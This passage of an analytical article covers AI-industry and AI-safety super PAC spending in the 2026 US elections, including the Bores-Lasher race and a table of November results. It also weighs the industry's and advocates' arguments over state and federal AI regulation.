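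Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against Bores. Public First alone spent an estimated total of about $15 million supporting him, and estimates for all the pro-safety groups together reach $19 million. Bores still lost to another state legislator, Micah Lasher, by 39 percent to 35, according to City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* (2026).

Leading the Future could reasonably count the result as a win because it had kept a leading advocate of AI regulation out of Congress. But the winner, Lasher, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, supported a pause on new data centres, and later endorsed aggressive federal regulation of AI companies. In the victory speech, Lasher told the two AI companies involved, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you".

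Calvin of Encode argued that the attack had helped Bores, telling Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved and that the backlash brought the campaign "within a few thousand votes" of winning. That is plausible, but Bores also had about twice as much outside money behind him as the super PAC spent against him, and candidates often rise from single digits as voters learn their names. Lasher had advantages unrelated to AI, including endorsements from the retiring congressman and the governor and $10 million from former mayor Michael Bloomberg. One race with so many other influences can't show whether AI money helped or hurt any candidate.

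### The November 2026 results

According to a count that Sataua cites, the AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, most of it before November. The table covers general-election races in which either network or a smaller ally took a side. The figures come from Sataua and from White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*.

| Race | Leading the Future and allies | Safety groups | Result |
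|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | | Graham lost |
| Montana, 1st District | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | | Flint conceded |
| North Carolina, 1st District | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R), in the primary | $612,000 against Buckhout | Buckhout lost |
| Florida, 25th District | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D) | $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won |
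| Colorado, 8th District | | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |
| Alabama, 2nd District | | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R), in the primary | Marques lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | | About $270,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts won |

White puts the South Carolina spending lower, at nearly $4.1 million. Even at that figure, it was the most the industry spent on a competitive general election. The winner, Annie Andrews, used the spending against her opponent, whom she called "Data Center Darline". Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, quotes Public First calling election night "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

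That overstates what the results show. Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that Democrats won control of Congress, so most Republicans in close races were at risk of losing whoever paid for their advertisements. Public First also backed Republicans who lost. Overall win rates are no better a measure, because both AI and crypto groups give money to candidates who are certain to win anyway.

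Leading the Future showed signs of weakness before election day. It received no new donations in the third quarter, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). Brockman had withdrawn a $25 million donation after protests from OpenAI's staff. A spokesman for Ron Conway, the investor who had reportedly lobbied against SB 1047, said Conway regretted donating. The super PAC spent $200,000 on Representative Moran, who had co-sponsored an AI Kill Switch Act. It finished the election with just over $20 million unspent.

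The industry's money had also become a campaign issue. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026), a study by a group that campaigns against large technology companies, found advertisements about the industry's power in 136 federal and governors' races, compared with two advertisements that mentioned Big Tech from 2020 to 2024. Many of the advertisements in those 136 races were about electricity bills and data centres. Voters who are angry about a data centre don't necessarily care whether a company publishes a safety framework, and a survey that Rogelberg cites ranked AI 29th of 39 issues in importance to voters.

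### The industry's case and the advocates' reply

The companies' best argument is that state laws could conflict. Each of the fifty states could define a frontier model differently and set its own deadlines, and a company that sells one product nationwide would have to comply with all of them. Congress is the natural place to regulate a technology that crosses state borders.

Advocates reply that the state laws mostly do not conflict. California, New York and Illinois copied one another's text, and a company that reports an incident within New York's 72 hours will usually also meet California's 15-day deadline. Additional duties, such as the Illinois audit, cost money but do not prevent a company from obeying another state's law, and they fall on companies with over $500 million in revenue. The case against differing state rules is stronger for laws on hiring, chatbots and other uses of AI,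 which vary more and affect smaller firms. Advocates also object that the 2025 ban would have removed state rules before Congress had passed any of its own.

The second argument is that if American companies must wait months for permission to release a model, a Chinese competitor may overtake them, and the world may then depend on models that American law cannot reach. This is a serious objection to licences, but a much weaker one to a duty to publish and follow a safety framework, which delays a release very little. Advocates can add that Nvidia, which joined the 2024 campaign, also fought the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American chip buyers priority.

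The industry's defenders say a small group of donors has had far too much influence. Vlasto and Zac Moffatt, who lead the super PAC Leading the Future, described "a vast force" that wanted to slow AI down and presented their group as the counterweight. Kovacevich thinks the super PAC might never have existed if Anthropic had not promoted state laws. James Lewis, a former diplomat quoted by Earle, suspects a commercial motive: "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors."

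The complaint that a few donors funded the field was reasonable in 2023, when Open Philanthropy paid for so much of it. But it doesn't justify leaving the matter to the companies, because Leading the Future also got most of its money from a few people. The Center for AI Policy accepted that industry should have a say and could help remove unnecessary burdens from a bill, but objected that the large companies had opposed every mandatory safeguard instead of improving any of them.

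That was less true by 2026. OpenAI had supported the Illinois law, and in June, Vlasto told Axios that Leading the Future would back candidates who wanted a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails". The two networks still disagreed about how strong the guardrails should be and whether states could add to them.
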